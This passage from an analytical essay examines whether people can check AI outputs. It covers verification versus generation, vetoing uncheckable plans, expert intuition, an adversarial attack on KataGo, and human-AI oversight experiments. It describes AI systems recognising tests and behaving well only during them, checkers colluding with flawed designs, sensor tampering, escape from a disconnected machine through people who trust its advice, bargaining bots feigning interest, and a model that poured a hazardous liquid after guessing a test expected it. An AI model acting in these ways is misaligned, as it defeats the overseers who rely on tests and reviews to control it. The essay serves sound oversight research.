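One objection to the premise about options is that people can judge a plan without knowing the alternatives. If the engineer's agent proposes to speed up the nightly report by adding an index to one table, she doesn't need to know about the thousand alternatives it discarded. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report about the vault, raises a different objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He finds it very unclear whether AI systems will understand many things that people don't. Their understanding might be similar to ours or even weaker, and they might be influential because they are fast and cheap. That is plausible, but a fast system that tries a million ordinary options has still considered some that the engineer hasn't, so his doubt weakens the premise about missing facts more than the premise about options.

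The options that she misses do matter when she has to make a claim about all of them. Let *x* be a plan, let *w* be a way things could go once someone carries it out, and let *H*(*x*, *w*) mean that the plan then does serious harm. Leaving probabilities aside, the two verdicts she might give are

$$\text{dangerous: } \exists w\; H(x,w) \qquad\qquad \text{safe: } \forall w\; \neg H(x,w)$$

A reviewer can show that a plan is dangerous by finding one course of events in which it does harm, but to show that it is safe, she has to cover every course of events, including those she would never think of. An engineer who notices that a plan sends card numbers out of the company has found a harmful course of events and doesn't need to look for others. Yudkowsky's argument is about certifying safety, and it can be correct even if people can recognise many dangerous plans.

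We only partly know the world that an AI's output will affect, but the same is true of everything people produce. A drug company doesn't know everything its pill will do in the body. People handle this by trying things on a small scale first, making sure they can undo what they did, and relying on limits that hold whatever the details are. One example in the literature that Yampolskiy reviews is that even an arbitrarily clever agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. We know the rules of chemistry well enough to say this without reading the recipe. An engineer can similarly rule out whole classes of plans by running the agent on a machine with no network connection.

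Yudkowsky answers that people still read a disconnected machine's output, and he thinks this is probably enough for a system much smarter than humans to escape. He gives no evidence for this beyond our poor understanding of minds, and it would apply only to systems well beyond human ability. But he does identify the main weakness of disconnecting a machine, which is that it can still act through anyone who trusts its advice.

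### Whether checking is easier than producing

Yudkowsky supports the premise about missing facts by pointing out that the system knows at least that this series of actions leads to the result we want, which we didn't know. This is correct, but it does little to show that we couldn't check the actions. A man who has forgotten the combination of his safe also lacks a fact, but he can check the number in seconds once somebody tells him.

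Christiano thinks most research and development is like the safe. He writes that checking is "much, much easier" than producing in virtually every domain, and he calls Yudkowsky's denial "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In the discussion that followed, people pointed out that it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, to test a graphics chip than to build one, and to see that quantum mechanics fits the data than to come up with it.

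John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), replies that such examples come from a biased sample. NP is a class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that, for some of these problems, finding a solution is far harder than checking one. But a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions can be checked quickly, so Wentworth says this shows only that checking is easier than producing among problems that are easy to check.

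His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can easily write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and then stops. But no general method can check, for every program, whether it halts, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

The counterexample is less damaging than it looks, because the producer has to write only one easy program while the checker has to judge all programs. Suppose instead that someone asks for a product of exactly two primes, and the producer multiplies 89 by 97 and writes down 8,633. A checker who gets only that number has to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and finds the first factor on her 24th attempt. If the producer also writes down the two factors, she needs one multiplication and eight small divisions (to confirm that 89 and 97 are prime). With numbers several hundred digits long, finding the factors can be beyond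 any existing computer, while checking them takes a moment. So the difficulty of checking depends a lot on what information comes with the output, and the checker can insist on getting that information. A program can likewise come with a proof that it halts.

Wentworth's stronger argument is about buyers who don't know what to look for. A chair feels comfortable in the shop, but months later its owner has a sore neck and doesn't know why. A customer who pays for an app can see that it works, but not whether it has security holes. Wentworth thinks most of the things in his house have faults like these, and that the alignment research AI systems deliver will too. His critics answered that it is still easier to judge a chair than to build one. That's true, and the owner does eventually learn something from his sore neck. But he learns it after buying the chair, which is tolerable only because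 he can buy another.

Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming one that somebody points out is usually easy, because it takes only one *w*. Christiano therefore wants to train AI systems to raise compelling objections to one another's proposals, so that people only have to judge the objections. But when the objections stop, people know only that the objector found no more. Yudkowsky also expects sufficiently intelligent systems to strike a bargain in which the checker lets a flawed design through in exchange for a share of the gains. Each system would have to verify what the other had committed to. Christiano thinks early systems will be far too messy for that, and that trainers can select a checker that wins arguments, whatever its incentives.

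In a footnote to the same essay, Christiano lists the possibility that a system might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts or ways of reasoning so unfamiliar that people couldn't recognise the tampering even if they examined the plan for a very long time. Both men accept that there could be outputs that people can't check, but they disagree about how often people would need one.

### Rejecting whatever one cannot follow

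An observer can reject an output she can't check. If a programmer gives her code and she can't tell whether it halts, she can send it back and ask for something clearer. Rejecting every such output would seem to make the problem of uncheckable outputs harmless, though she would lose some useful ones.

Suppose the engineer reviews 1,000 plans from her agent. Of these, 980 are harmless and useful, and 20 are dangerous.

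| What happens when she reads the plan | Harmless plans | Dangerous plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She follows it and judges it correctly | 600 | 5 |
| She thinks she follows it, but misses the danger | – | 3 |
| She knows that she can't follow it | 380 | 12 |

If she approves every plan in which she sees no danger, she approves 995, of which 15 are dangerous (1.5%). With the veto she approves 603, of which 3 are dangerous (0.5%). The veto blocks 12 dangerous plans and 380 useful ones, or about 32 useful plans for each dangerous one. It is worth using if the average dangerous plan does more than about 32 times as much harm as the average useful plan does good.

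That calculation treats all useful plans as equally valuable, which favours the veto. If Yudkowsky is even partly right that the best plans rely on facts people lack, the 380 useful plans she can't follow are worth more than the 600 she can. Suppose a plan she can follow saves one hour and one she can't follow saves ten. The veto then loses 3,800 of 4,400 hours, or 86% of the benefit, and is worth using only if a dangerous plan would lose more than about 317 hours. A catastrophe would lose far more than that. But a company whose agents mostly make ordinary mistakes will be tempted to drop the veto, especially if a competitor already has.

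Someone who can't factor a 300-digit number can still check the factors by multiplying them, and the system that found the factors isn't weaker than the person checking. So Yudkowsky goes too far in point 30 when he claims that a system whose plans we can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than people in that domain. He would say that the veto leaves nothing worth having, but how much we lose through it depends on how many valuable plans can be checked this way, and nobody has counted.

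The three dangerous plans that she thought she understood are a more serious problem, because she can use the veto only on plans she knows she can't follow. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. The readers were experts in a subject with unusually strict standards, and nobody was trying to fool them. They could have rejected the proof as unclear at any time, but they had no reason to because it seemed clear.

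Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, give reasons to expect more such errors from AI systems than from people. One reason is that AI systems can make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. In their example, an AI agent writes a test for whether another model is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim. The agent saves the test as "scheming_test.py". A reviewer can follow every line of the file and still not notice that its name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so reviewers are not used to checking for it.

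The other reason is that training on human approval rewards a system for work that looks right. Training makes the errors that reviewers catch rarer, so the remaining errors collect where reviewers are weakest. This can happen without any intention to deceive, and a veto can make it worse. Suppose the agent learns to present all its plans so that the engineer feels she follows them. If she still misses the danger in 3 out of 8 dangerous plans that she thinks she understands, about 7 or 8 of the 20 dangerous plans get past her, instead of 3. She also gets the 380 useful plans back, so the change looks like a great success.

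### Experiment, proof and argument

How much this matters depends on what kind of work the system is doing. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates work that people can check by experiment or by formal methods, such as mathematical proof, from conceptual research, which they can check only by thinking about the argument. If the agent claims that the report now finishes in twenty minutes, the engineer can run it and see. If it claims that a new sorting routine always gives the same result as the old one, a proof may settle the matter. But if it claims that the company can safely give it every password next year, she can't test or prove that, so she can only read its reasons and see whether they convince her.

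Carlsmith is hopeful about checkable outputs and much less hopeful about the rest. He thinks people have a poor record of settling questions by argument alone, and cites philosophy, futurism and political debate. He suggests improving that record by experimenting on the review process, for example by planting errors in arguments and measuring which review methods find them. This tests reviewers only on errors that somebody thought to plant, so it works better against carelessness than against a blind spot that everyone shares.

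Bowkis and colleagues say that judging whether an AI system is safe to release depends heavily on argument. Researchers can't try out a dangerous system where it could do serious harm just to see whether it does, so they have to test for something else, such as honesty in staged situations, and then argue about how well the results predict behaviour in real use. They also have to combine many results whose errors may be related. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system. All five will pass it once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they all miss the same systems. The final estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of 10,000 even if all five results are reported correctly.

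In most sciences, evidence eventually corrects such mistakes. Physicists long believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that with a dangerous AI system, the correcting evidence might be the disaster itself. Carlsmith would reply that engineers already launch rockets and run nuclear plants without learning from a disaster each time, because long experience with the parts lets them extend what they know to cases they haven't tried. The comparison is fair if AI researchers come to understand their systems as well as rocket engineers understand rockets.

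### Behaviour under test

Carlsmith's hopes for experiments on how AI systems behave depend on one condition, that the systems are not deliberately distorting the evidence. Yudkowsky's premise about misleading outputs implies that this condition fails. How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. A proof can be checked even if its author is dishonest. But Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary man would find one so hard to invent. The alibi would be worth little if it came from someone who could effortlessly invent any alibi. Most evidence that a system is well behaved resembles the alibi, because it uses good conduct in a test to predict good conduct elsewhere, and a system that recognises tests could behave well only during them.

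Christiano accepts that a system might do this but denies that it would take people by surprise. Researchers can study in advance how a model comes to look better than it is, using systems too weak to do much damage, and he thinks they can learn a lot this way. He wrote this in 2022, and such research is now common. Meanwhile, testing has become harder because models recognise tests more often and, as Bengio and colleagues add, more often exploit loopholes in them.

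*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) examines what safety claims are still worth when a model can recognise a test. It reports that Anthropic looked for internal patterns consistent with such recognition in one of its models, and found them in about 26% of the problems in a well-known set of programming tasks, 16% of a test for destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. However, programming tasks and chats differ in more than whether they are tests. The paper also describes training by OpenAI that reduced covert misbehaviour in tests but made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from models that noticed the test.

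The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently in it. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, some in a single exchange and some in continuous control of a simulated robot, and finds no systematic effect of suspecting a test on outcomes. However, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. Two more models showed a difference in the same direction. Suspicion may have made these models more careful, or the most blatant hazards may have both looked like tests and been easy to refuse. In one episode, the model wrote that this was probably a simulated test in which the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but it guessed that the test required it to pour the liquid, and did so.

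A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always invalidate the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the setting. If a request to delete every backup looks like a test wherever it appears, it will look like one in real use too, so the model's behaviour in the test remains a reasonable guide to its behaviour in use. The test is misleading when something about its setting, such as an artificial file system, reveals that it is a test.

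Testers can make the setting more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared hand-made tests of GPT-5.2 with tests that imitate its real use. It used three measures of how far the model could or did recognise a test. On these, the imitations came within 2.6 times the rate in real use, while the hand-made tests scored substantially higher. This weakens the premise for everyday misbehaviour, which imitated traffic will contain. The result weakens the premise less for rare opportunities to do great harm, because ordinary traffic may contain no example to imitate, and a specially written test can again look like a test.

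### Which outputs she can know she has checked

Someone who could not find the factors of 8,633 can still check the answer 89 × 97 by multiplying. But a given observer, with given means of checking, will be unable to check some outputs. This would be fairly harmless if she always knew which ones they were, because she could then reject them and do without them.

Someone who could not have produced an output can sometimes still tell whether she has checked it. Some checks work no matter who made the output or how little she understands of it. If she multiplies the proposed factors of a number, or runs a new report on a copy of the data, she knows what she has checked. If she has only read a plan and found that it makes sense, she doesn't, because a plan she has misunderstood can seem as sensible to her as one she has understood. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds for outputs she can judge only by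 whether they make sense to her, and so far these include the claim that a powerful system is safe to release.

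## When intuition about unfamiliar behaviour can be trusted

An engineer who can't test what an agent has written usually still has an intuition about it. A line in the log may look wrong to her before she can say why, because it resembles cases she remembers. She doesn't need to understand the agent to make this judgement, so intuition could be useful for opaque systems. Its value depends on which cases she remembers and whether she ever found out how they ended.

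### Firefighters and political forecasters

The psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts whose hunches were right. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his running experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong. When the two compared their views, they expected to disagree and mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement:

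- The environment has stable cues, meaning things a person could notice that regularly go together with what happens next.
- The person has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that comes quickly and leaves little doubt.

In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expert judgement emerges only under identifiable conditions.

Officers who command crews at fires usually satisfy both conditions. Klein's team found that most of them thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem, rather than choosing between two plans as the team had expected. This method works because a building that is about to collapse probably gives early signs, and the officers have had more than a decade to learn what follows such signs.

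Long-range political forecasters have neither a predictable environment nor good feedback. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, since large historical developments are too complex to forecast and more experience doesn't help. Feedback is poor because forecasters must wait twenty years to learn whether a twenty-year forecast was right.

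A forecaster can feel as sure as a fire officer, because confidence depends largely on whether the information fits together, even when it is sparse and poor. Skill at one task also does not guarantee skill at another. An officer who judges house fires well may misjudge a fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding, because he has never had the chance to learn from such a fire.

The closest parallel to people judging opaque systems is nurses in intensive care units for newborns. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues they had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on her experience with adults would have misread them.

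### What a reviewer of AI agents can learn

Some cues in an agent's log are stable because break-ins follow patterns that don't depend on who is breaking in. Someone who has investigated break-ins for years can reasonably trust her alarm when an agent uses a borrowed password and then disables a monitor. She learned to recognise this pattern from human intruders, but the servers, passwords and damage are the same.

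Cues to what the agent is trying to do are much less stable. A reviewer might notice that one model writes unusually long comments before it misbehaves. That may be a good cue, but the company will probably replace the model within months, and the next one may write long comments all the time. Training can also remove the long comments without stopping the misbehaviour.

Getting enough practice is an even bigger problem. Say that one run in 1,000 is dangerous and that a reviewer reads 50 runs a day. She meets a dangerous run about once every 20 working days, or 12 times in a 240-day working year. If half of these are ever discovered, she has six cases a year to learn from. If the company changes models every six months, she has three cases per model to tell apart from about 6,000 harmless runs. Three is very few, even if, as Kahneman and Klein point out, a child doesn't need thousands of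 examples to tell dogs from cats.

The feedback a reviewer does get may mislead her. If she stops a run, she usually can't find out whether it would have done harm. If she lets a run through and the harm stays hidden, she remembers it as harmless. Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case of misleading feedback, in which an early 20th-century doctor often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. The reviewer doesn't cause the harm she predicts, but if she stops every run that feels odd and no disaster follows, she too may come to think highly of her intuition.

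She can therefore trust some of her reactions to the same log more than others. Her sense that an action is dangerous on this company's network may rest on years of practice, but she has had hardly any practice at judging whether the agent "means well". She can't tell which reaction is more reliable by how sure she feels.

### Judging a machine as if it were a person

People who lack experience with AI systems rely on other experience instead, mostly their experience with people. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) explains this with research on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to other things. We anthropomorphise because our knowledge of people comes easily to mind and because we want to feel competent with things whose inner workings we can't see. The paper adds that AI experts are under this pressure too, since their jobs depend on appearing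 competent.

Inferring one ability from another works well when we judge people. Someone who can solve calculus problems can almost certainly add, because people learn to add first. An AI system may have learned both at once from the same text, so the inference may not hold. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be closely correlated, and continued to expect this after seeing evidence against it.

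Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one answer to another. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how the model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples from 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer did not change people's estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change them.

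They then trained a small language model to imitate how people had changed their minds, and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight AI models. Let *y* be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the estimated human belief that it will. The score, which sums over many questions, is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum \left[\,y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)\,\right]}{\sum \left[\,y + \alpha(1-y)\,\right]}$$

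A user who considers relying on a wrong answer *α* times as bad as passing up a right one should rely on the model only if *b* is at least *α*/(1+*α*). This threshold is 50% for *α* = 1 and 99% for *α* = 99.

At 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) and Alpaca, a small model, had the worst (0.466). At 99%, Alpaca had the best (0.392) and GPT-4 the worst (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious. Their hypothetical example compares a model that can do only arithmetic with one that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who correctly sees the weaker model's limits asks it only arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers. If he assumes the stronger model can do all mathematics and asks it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, he gets 100 wrong answers out of 300.

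The reversal is weak evidence, because a gap of 0.013, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, could be partly chance. The level of the scores is more worrying. When *α* is 99, the score is close to people's average doubt about wrong answers, so a score of about 0.38 means that they would have given them a little over a 60% chance of being right. This was roughly true of all eight models. But the people had seen only one earlier answer, from an unnamed model, and somebody who works with one system for weeks has much more evidence to judge it by.

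### Easy for people, hard for the model

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models fail where people would expect them to. The researchers tested 32 models from three families on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. They scored each task's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people thought an average person would fail at it.

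The models generally failed more often on tasks that people considered hard, so human judgements of difficulty are a useful guide. But no level of difficulty was low enough to rule out errors. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard tasks, and no model in the LLaMA family got 60% of the easiest tasks right, although some results were better, such as GPT-4's nearly perfect score on the easier science questions. Intuition carried over from judging people was therefore roughly right on average, but it failed on easy tasks, where people have the least reason to check the answers.

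Both studies are dated. Zhou and colleagues tested models released between 2020 and 2023 and left out systems that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in newer models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those models are now old too, and hand-picked examples don't give an error rate. Today's systems may make far fewer mistakes on easy tasks. If so, people's expectations would be more accurate, but people would be no better at noticing the exceptions.

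*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) had people predict what GPT-4o would choose in a series of economic decisions. Their predictions were closer to what people choose than to what GPT-4o chose. People therefore draw on human experience to guess a system's choices as well as its abilities, and its choices matter more to whether it is dangerous. An engineer who would never use another team's password may not expect an AI agent to do so.

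*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are less willing to use an AI tool when it fails on simple tasks rather than complex ones. The 577 participants watched a tool draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, it failed on one, three or five of either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each diagram it got right.

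More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more than failures on hard ones, because a person who can draw the hard ones wouldn't fail at the easy ones. But the bids were not significantly different, at 23 cents after easy failures and 25 after hard ones. People who had seen easy failures lowered their general expectations of AI slightly more, and Anthis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people rated a system as less accurate after easy mistakes. So an odd pattern of failure may change what people think of a system more than how much they use it.

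The bids also varied surprisingly little with the number of failures people saw. If the tool's success rate had carried over unchanged, a turn would have been worth 45 cents to people who saw one failure and 25 cents to people who saw five, a difference of 20 cents. The bids differed by 6 cents. The small gap may be partly sensible, since participants had to write their own instructions and may have doubted their skill at that.

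### Moves that looked like mistakes

Intuition can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem, and the board game Go has famous examples of both. Go suits intuition as well as anything does, because its rules never change and every game ends with a clear result.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players usually prefer the third or fourth. Professional commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game. In the fourth game AlphaGo answered a brilliant move by Lee with several moves that also looked like mistakes. Those moves were in fact mistakes, and Lee won. Experts had reacted in much the same way to the program's good and bad moves.

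Kahneman and Klein write that in a few activities, such as chess, a master will never meet a genuinely new challenge. AlphaGo's move 37 suggests an exception. Go professionals had learned, from thousands of games with prompt feedback, that strong players don't put a stone there. The cue was reliable as long as all strong players were people who had learned from other people. The board and the rules stayed the same in 2016, but a new kind of player made the cue unreliable. Experts can learn new cues, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess did, but first they need to find out that the old ones no longer work.

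### A weakness that nobody had noticed

By 2022 Go programs were far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program could query KataGo's network without limit, but in a game it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

A program trained to beat the Go-playing system KataGo first learned to make it pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. After the researchers blocked this method and trained the program again, it found a much more serious weakness. It could get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. The program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play well above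 the level of the best human players. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The attacking program lost to human amateurs, but people could copy its strategy. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. They had plenty of practice with quick feedback, but almost all of it came from ordinary games, in which good players don't try to build the positions that expose these weaknesses. They also had good reason to assume that a player of KataGo's strength would see that a big group was in danger, because any person of that strength would.

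KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training, and the original attack almost stopped working. After further training, the attacking program won 47% of 400 games against an updated version from May 2023, still using the ring but in a slightly different way. People who had seen the first repair work might easily have concluded that the weakness was gone.

### The bots that stopped speaking English

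Researchers at Facebook trained chatbots to bargain with each other over items. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) reports that the bots bargained much better when they were trained to achieve their goals and not just to imitate what people had written. A bot can make a good deal in bad English, and two of them, Bob and Alice, began repeating words in strings such as "i can i i".

IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking* told readers that the bots had made up a language observers could not understand and that people found this "scary". Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traced how the story grew into fears of a robot uprising, even though the researchers had only reprogrammed the bots. One researcher explained that the team wanted bots that could talk to people, which these could not do. Dhruv Batra, another researcher on the project,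 called the coverage irresponsible, according to Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017). Facebook's staff had an interest in calming the public, but their explanation is convincing. The bots could only haggle, and training that rewarded deals did little to keep them using English.

The Independent reports that the bots in the same experiment also learned to feign interest in an item so that they could later pretend to make a sacrifice by giving it up. This could do little harm in a bargaining game, but a system that misleads others when it gains by doing so is a much stronger reason for concern than one that repeats words. The deception attracted less alarm than the repetition, perhaps because people often haggle this way.

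### Wrong without looking strange

Readers also can't rely on intuition to catch errors that look like correct text. A report that says 3,913 plus 92 is 4,105 looks as ordinary as one that gives the correct total, 4,005. Zhou and colleagues found that older, cruder models often failed to give any usable answer, so readers could at least see that something was wrong. Newer models instead gave plausible wrong answers, which people checking the outputs often accepted.

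People feel confident when information fits together, so a fluent and consistent text will make them confident whether or not it is true. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. The paper is mainly about people who overestimate a system and then put in less effort and oversight. It also describes people who reject a forecasting program after seeing it make mistakes, even if they have seen it do better than a human forecaster.

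### Unease as a reason to look closer

Klein's side has a good reply, which is that people can treat unease as a reason to investigate without concluding that anything is wrong. Experienced doctors sometimes notice that a case fits no familiar pattern, and this prompts them to search properly for the cause. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to notice such anomalies as a mark of expertise. The Facebook episode also supports the reply, because the researchers looked into the odd text, understood it and changed the training, with little trouble to anyone.

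How much unease helps depends on its hit rate and false alarm rate. Suppose a team glances at all of the company's 10,000 nightly runs, of which 10 are dangerous, and feels uneasy about 60% of the dangerous runs and 6% of the harmless ones. The team then has about 605 runs to examine, 6 of them dangerous. About 99% of these runs are harmless, but a random sample of the same size would contain only 0.6 dangerous runs on average. At ten minutes a run, the team spends about 17 hours for each dangerous run it finds, which is worthwhile if the danger is a break-in.

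If dangerous runs cause unease no more often than harmless ones, using unease to choose which runs to examine works no better than choosing at random. It works worse than random if dangerous runs tend to look more normal than the rest, which could happen if training has rewarded the agent for work that looks right. Even with the favourable numbers, four dangerous runs made nobody uneasy, so the team still needs to examine some of the runs that felt fine.

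We can't use Move 37, the ring in Go or the Facebook bots to estimate how often dangerous and harmless runs make people uneasy. People remember them because they are striking, and nobody counted the ordinary cases around them. We can't estimate this from the experiments by Vafa, Zhou and Anthis and their colleagues either. Those experiments measured what people expect, accept or pay for, and the failures in them were wrong answers and bad diagrams, not dangerous acts.

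A suitable test of reviewers' intuition would collect many odd-looking runs, some dangerous and some harmless, and match the two groups so that independent raters find them equally strange. Otherwise, a reviewer could score well just by reacting to strangeness. The test would also include dangerous runs that look ordinary. Reviewers would record their unease before learning the outcome, which the testers would establish without relying on another person's impression, for example by staging the danger themselves or tracing where the data went. If reviewers were uneasy about clearly more of the dangerous odd runs than the harmless odd ones, their unease would indicate more than strangeness.

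Reviewers should also have to beat a simple rule, such as flagging every run that uses a password nobody gave the agent. Kahneman and Klein note that simple formulas often outperform experts where cues are weak, mainly because they treat the same case the same way every time. The testers should then repeat the exercise with a model the reviewers have never seen, because the reviewers will have to judge an unfamiliar model a few months later.

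If reviewers passed, the next step would be to ask them what they had noticed, as the researchers did with the nurses. The researchers confirmed those findings with nurses at another hospital and turned the cues into a course for beginners. They could do this because it soon became clear which babies really had an infection.

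## How well people detect bad outputs when tested

Researchers who test how well people judge AI outputs mostly use outputs whose quality is already known, because they need a standard to check the judgments against. They can then count how often people approve a bad output and how often people reject a good one.

### People and an AI model on the same questions

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, and know of no larger set of such tasks. The paid participants came from the website Prolific and were not specialists in security or in the subjects they judged. At least three people answered each question separately, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

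Three of the eight collections of questions, with 1,210 questions between them, deal with dangerous or deceptive behaviour:

- In SafeAgentBench, people decide whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it.
- In Liar's Bench, they decide whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive.
- In SHADE-Arena, they read the record of an AI agent's work and decide whether its behaviour is suspicious.

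The remaining questions are about facts, customs, bias, puzzles and which of two replies a user preferred. Shi and colleagues accepted a collection of questions only if at least 90% of its answer key was correct, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

The committees were right on 62.5% of all questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. The scores are close partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted tasks that are still hard for AI models, so they kept only collections on which a trial model scored below 70%. For example, they dropped a test of finding hidden flaws in programs because the trial model got 95.8% of it right. People may be far behind AI models on the tasks they left out.

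The committees and Sonnet often failed on different questions. Both were right on 49.8%, only the committee on 12.7%, only Sonnet on 15.5%, and neither on 22.0%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore be right on

$$65.3\% + 12.7\% = 78.0\%$$

of the questions. But the errors still overlapped a good deal. The committees were right on only 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, well below their 62.5% overall, so many questions must have been hard for people and model alike. A second AI model would have helped less than the people did. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, people and a model scored 0.41, while Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.60.

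People were especially useful on the household robot tasks. Among short tasks with fully specified objects and actions, they refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 unsafe ones that people accepted. Some of this was caution, since people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only 1 safe task that people accepted. People were more lenient than Sonnet in the insider trading part of Liar's Bench. Sonnet wrongly judged the assistant deceptive in 31 cases that people judged correctly, but it also caught 4 deceptions that people missed.

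### What help from an AI did to people's corrections

Other groups answered the same questions with help from an AI. In one condition, Sonnet suggested up to three answters with a short reason for each, in random order so people couldn't tell which it ranked highest. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it had high confidence in, and left the rest to the person.

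Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions, against 62.5% without help. But the average hides a large shift, which is easier to see per 1,000 questions:

| | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committee right without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Committee right with suggested answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

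With suggested answers, people agreed with Sonnet more often when it was right, but their accuracy on the questions it got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With the smaller questions, accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy barely changed, so someone looking only at that figure would hardly have noticed that people had become worse at catching the models' mistakes.

Committees also recognised fewer unsafe robot plans when they had help. Among plans described in detail, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions. People with help judged safe plans more accurately, however, and overall accuracy on the held-out robot questions fell by only 2.1 points with suggested answers and 0.6 points with the smaller questions. The help may therefore have made people more willing to approve plans without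 making them much worse at telling safe from unsafe. That would still be a bad result if approving an unsafe plan does far more harm than refusing a safe one.

Seeing the right answer among the suggestions did not help people much. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on the questions about users' preferences. People had little left to do on the smaller questions. On the questions about customs, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller ones.

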